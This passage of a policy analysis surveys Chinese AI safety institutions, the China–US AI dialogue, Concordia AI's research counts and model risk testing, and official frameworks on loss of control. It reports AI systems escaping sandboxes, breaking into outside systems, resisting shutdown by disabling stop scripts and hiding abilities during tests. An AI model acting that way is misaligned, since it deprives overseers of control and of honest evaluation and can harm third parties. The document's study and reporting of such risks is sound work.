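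The commitments that followed were less impressive. The plenary released a new version of the Chinese industry pledges, and five more companies joined, bringing the total to 22. Signatories now promised to take part in international exchanges on safety and to prevent risks in "frontier fields". But the new text did not define those risks, and it dropped the earlier references to AI agents and to AI that controls robots. A new website listed 43 practices for carrying out the pledges, most too general to show what any particular company does. On the Carnegie test, CnAISDA showed that it could attract officials and companies, but it obtained little from the companies. A later commentary, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, likewise found that CnAISDA still faced obstacles in turning ambition into influence.

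In 2026 CnAISDA returned to WAIC with a closed-door evening meeting on 18 July, two days after WAICO's agreement was signed. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

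The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards. The published account mentions no joint test, shared data or agreement with a foreign institute. It lists the same eight founding institutions as in February 2025.

### How serious are the doubts?

Singer and colleagues' main finding in the Carnegie study is that CnAISDA was built to represent China abroad and had yet to affect policy at home. They question what the association is for if its members already do the work. Their own answer, a fair one, is that foreign institutes now have one clear point of contact, while in 2024 they would have had to guess which of several rival bodies spoke for China. Still, the role of safety research institutions was on the agenda again at the July 2026 meeting, so the question of mandate was apparently still open after 17 months.

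The doubt about testing is more serious. CnAISDA could answer it without a laboratory if its members published tests that outsiders can repeat. Yao told the 2026 meeting that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. Singapore's work with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is a precedent, but it involved only one member and came before CnAISDA had done much. If a foreign institute repeated a Chinese member's test and published the result, that would be better evidence than another conference.

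The doubt about official backing has weakened the most. Fu wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA had government support, but did not identify the department. That July, Huo Fupeng told the plenary that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Huo heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and Concordia AI calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official. The Carnegie study had already suggested that the commission might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance is consistent with that but does not prove it, and government support does not necessarily include a budget or legal powers.

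Singer and colleagues also suspect that Party leaders back CnAISDA mostly because they want a part in international discussions. But the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Leaders can want both safety and a part in those discussions. The motive may not matter much to a foreign institute, as long as the Chinese experts who take part can share real results.

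American policy limits what US and Chinese safety institutes can share. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and many US policymakers fear that technical cooperation would improve Chinese capabilities with military uses. Britain and Singapore look like easier partners for China, and the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations before.

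### The Singapore Consensus and the China–US dialogue

Scientists can also cooperate without an institute that represents their country. The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, sets out shared priorities for AI safety research, and five Chinese members sit on the steering committee for the 2026 edition. Agreeing on what to study is easier than exchanging test results, because nobody has to reveal the weaknesses of a national company's model. For the same reason, governments learn little about any particular model from such an agreement.

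The official China–US AI dialogue could fill some of that gap. The two countries agreed to set it up when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They had not formally discussed AI risks since a single meeting in May 2024, although later that year they agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

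Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises Chinese experts' broader hopes. Xiao Qian thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. One of her worries was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing risk.

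Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on model evaluation and incident reporting but insisted that they be reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept a passive role in compliance frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She also argued that global AI governance cannot become a closed club of technological powers and must include the Global South. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, came close to the opposite view, arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead the world to an effective framework. If they are right, the UN's equal treatment of 193 states matters less for frontier risks than scholars who see the UN as the main channel suppose.

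Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they began about four months after it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry saying the first session was held during trade consultations in September. When Xi visited the White House later that month, both sides announced another exchange for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements. In its statement, the US calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but this is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

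Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods and an incident channel were both on Xiao's list in May, though nothing shows that either government took them from her. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

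The Shenzhen meeting helped the dialogue only modestly. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That extends the principle of the 2024 nuclear understanding but does not cover civilian frontier models. It is not publicly clear whether the exchange planned for November took place. The September statements on the dialogue do not name an institution on either side to handle model testing. CnAISDA would be an obvious candidate in China, if its members were willing to share their results with it.

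## What Concordia AI's reports show about safety work in China

A lot depends on what happens inside China, whether countries cooperate through the UN or between safety institutes. Scholars such as Xue Lan warn foreign audiences about loss of control, but their warnings count for more if Chinese companies test for it and regulators require them to. Much of the English-language evidence on whether this is happening comes from Concordia AI, which has surveyed the field since 2023 and now also tests models itself.

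Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, which takes part in the safety work it reports on. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it held its own safety forum at WAIC in 2025 and again in 2026, when the speakers included Xue, Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse and a colleague contributed to a Peking University paper on AI deception. Concordia AI also ran a workshop on AI crises with Xue's institute during the 2026 Munich Security Conference, according to issue #26 of the newsletter.

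These ties give Concordia AI access that an outsider would lack, but it has to stay on good terms with people whose work it assesses. It still publishes unflattering results about Chinese models.

### The reports, 2023 to 2026

The first "State of AI Safety in China" report came out in October 2023, and Tse shared it with other participants at the Bletchley summit. It listed 13 key research groups.

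The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, covers technical research, domestic and international governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. For the research chapter, Concordia AI collected papers with a substantial Chinese contribution from April 2023 to May 2024. It included only work on frontier models, mostly large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. It then looked at the last two or three people listed on each paper, who usually guide the work, and counted a group as "key" if one of them had at least three papers.

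Output had averaged nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The number of key groups fell to 11, but only because Concordia AI had raised its standard for inclusion. It dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. Alignment, or getting models to behave as people intend, was the most popular subject. Few papers covered interpretability, partly because much of that research uses smaller models, which the count left out. Some researchers had started testing models for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological weapons. Industry associations had also set up AI safety projects, but these dealt mainly with content and data security.

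The monthly count of safety papers had reached about 36 by June 2025, the year the report's third edition came out. The fourth edition came out on 14 July 2026, three days before WAIC opened. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures as 57 papers in April 2026 and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

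So monthly output has nearly quadrupled in about two years. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is a six-month average and the later ones are for single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet. Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown, and the number of safety papers alone is not enough to tell whether safety's share of it has increased.

In 2024 most of the work concerned models that answer questions, but by early 2026 officials and researchers were worrying about agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The rapid spread of an agent called OpenClaw prompted warnings from the industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security, whose "safe lobster farming manual" became popular on social media. Thirteen companies had already signed commitments on agent safety in early February.

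Universities do not build most of the models that people use, so their papers matter for public safety only if developers or regulators use them. One way this can happen is through technical standards. In March 2026 TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, set up a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou Bowen. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. The committee's priorities for the year include agent safety and guardrails.

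Independent scrutiny looks like a harder problem. Nick Corvino, a writer on Chinese AI cited by EconoTimes, argues that safety researchers outside established institutions have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them. Foreign charities can fund work in China only by registering an office or going through a Chinese partner. The growth in papers has therefore come mostly from institutions that depend on the state, and has produced few outsiders who could check companies' claims.

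### Testing the models

Concordia AI's model tests are more useful because CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself. In late 2025, Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the first results, covers models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

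Standard test sets produce two scores. A Capability Score reflects what a model could do, such as exploiting a software flaw or correcting a laboratory protocol. A Safety Score reflects how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and stays honest. The Risk Index uses both, so if two models are equally capable, the one with weaker safeguards ranks as riskier.

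Loss of control is the hardest of the four to measure this way. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. This is a sensible but indirect measure, since a model could do well on honesty questions and still misbehave when it works alone for hours.

In the first report, the highest Risk Index on record had risen over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. This measure tracks the riskiest model released so far and can never fall, so the increases do not show that typical models got worse. Chinese developers had mixed results. Risk scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early in the three misuse areas and then improved, while the biological risk score for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. Only the Claude and GPT families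 consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks.

In the tests, open models were broadly as safe as closed ones, which gives some support to Chinese defenders of open release. But the tests cover models as released, and users can remove the safeguards afterwards.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions but have no comparably simple way to stop it from deceiving its testers. The next results, reported in August, showed that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the increase.

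That month, for example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American models have the same problem. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

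### What companies publish

Papers and outside tests don't show what developers do before they release a model. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked at that more directly by reviewing 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match published safety results to 31 specific models. Only nine models had such a result at or before launch, and the firm found no safety disclosure for 813.

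Companies may have run tests in private. The total also goes back to 2021 and counts every release equally, so the share for today's most capable models could be much higher. Still, nine results in time for launch is very few for an industry in which 22 companies have signed safety commitments.

Western companies do not do well on the most serious risks either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had begun to speak more openly about existential risk, but that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans. The institute's next index, in July 2026, again found that existential safety was the industry's weakest category. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, nor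 did xAI or France's Mistral. The gap between what companies say about safety and what they do is therefore not unique to China, although Chinese firms have published very little that would let outsiders measure it.

There are some signs that Chinese AI companies are doing more on safety. *AI Safety in China #25* noted that Z.ai and MiniMax discussed safety in their stock market listing documents. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter also covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's decision to curb Kimi's hacking abilities. A staged release or a curb on hacking can reduce the danger from a particular model, which signing a pledge cannot do by itself.

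According to Concordia AI, CAICT also published test results in November 2025 for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40% of more sophisticated malicious prompts.

CAICT has been less thorough on loss of control. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model tends to seek power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, noticed that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which models make things up. A new version in February 2026 restored the wider scope and added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only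 part of that list.

### Official statements on loss of control

Chinese officials have written about the risk of losing control of AI for longer than many foreigners realise. In September 2024, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

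CAICT was less alarmed about loss of control, which it ranked as a medium-to-low risk in November 2025, below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. The ranking was based on severity and the maturity of the technology as well as likelihood. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Counting maturity is a weakness for this kind of danger, because if the ranking rises only once the technology has matured, little time will be left to prepare.

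Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026 gave the subject more political weight. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but while discussing future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, calls the July speech his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. She doubts it proves that Chinese leaders worry about misaligned models the way AI safety researchers do. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech used human control in a broad sense that included preserving human judgement.

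TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, partly settles her doubt, at least for the regulators. It describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the scripts meant to stop them, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. Western alignment researchers study the same behaviours. The drafters warn that AI has begun to improve itself and ask whether its progress will outrun human foresight and control. They call for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks and name WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety.

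The framework is only guidance, however, and it also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can still judge companies against it (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). In May, the CAC and other agencies had already issued guidelines that tell developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

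Official concern has not led Beijing to support slowing down. When the head of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A government can fear loss of control and reject a slowdown without contradiction, particularly if it suspects that its rival would benefit. But Beijing's rejection limits what foreign governments can expect from the warnings.

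### The meanings of 安全

All of these documents use the word 安全, which can mean either safety or security. Concordia AI's 2024 report defines safety as protection against the broad harm an AI system could cause through accidents or misuse, and security as protection of the system itself against attack. The report counts only safety research and subjects that overlap with security, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

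Chinese regulators do not separate them this way. Framework 3.0 has a single catalogue of 安全 risks that includes models that resist shutdown, models that produce illegal content, and foreign export controls on chips.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and information control, thinks Western researchers overlook this and see more agreement than there is. He criticises Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for writing that China cares about the same safety risks, and two Carnegie researchers for seeing signs of convergence. His main evidence is a set of CAC standards from 2025. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions that accompany the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.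 Ten of the 17 companies that had signed China's industry safety commitments helped draft the standards.

Colville also tested three Chinese models. Asked in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work instead. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements have since become more deeply embedded in the technical standards.

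Colville's evidence shows that Chinese regulators put political security first, but it does not rule out concern about catastrophe, which can exist alongside censorship. A Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA (June 2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and Framework 3.0 is far more concrete than anything Colville could have read when he wrote. His criticism mostly does not apply to Concordia AI's paper counts because they leave out security research. The separation is imperfect, since one benchmark in the 2024 report tests models for "Chinese values, such as harmony" alongside ordinary harmlessness.

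His criticism is much stronger on enforcement. Before a company can legally launch a chatbot in China, it must file its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards, which put political content first. No comparable rule requires companies to test for deception or resistance to shutdown. Framework 3.0 is voluntary, and CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments.

The same filing system already lets regulators keep a model off the market until it passes a test, so they could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new institution. After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer expected China to increase capability testing before release and tighten the rules on what companies may publish. If that happens, the content of the compulsory tests will be better evidence of Chinese priorities than the number of papers or the wording of speeches.
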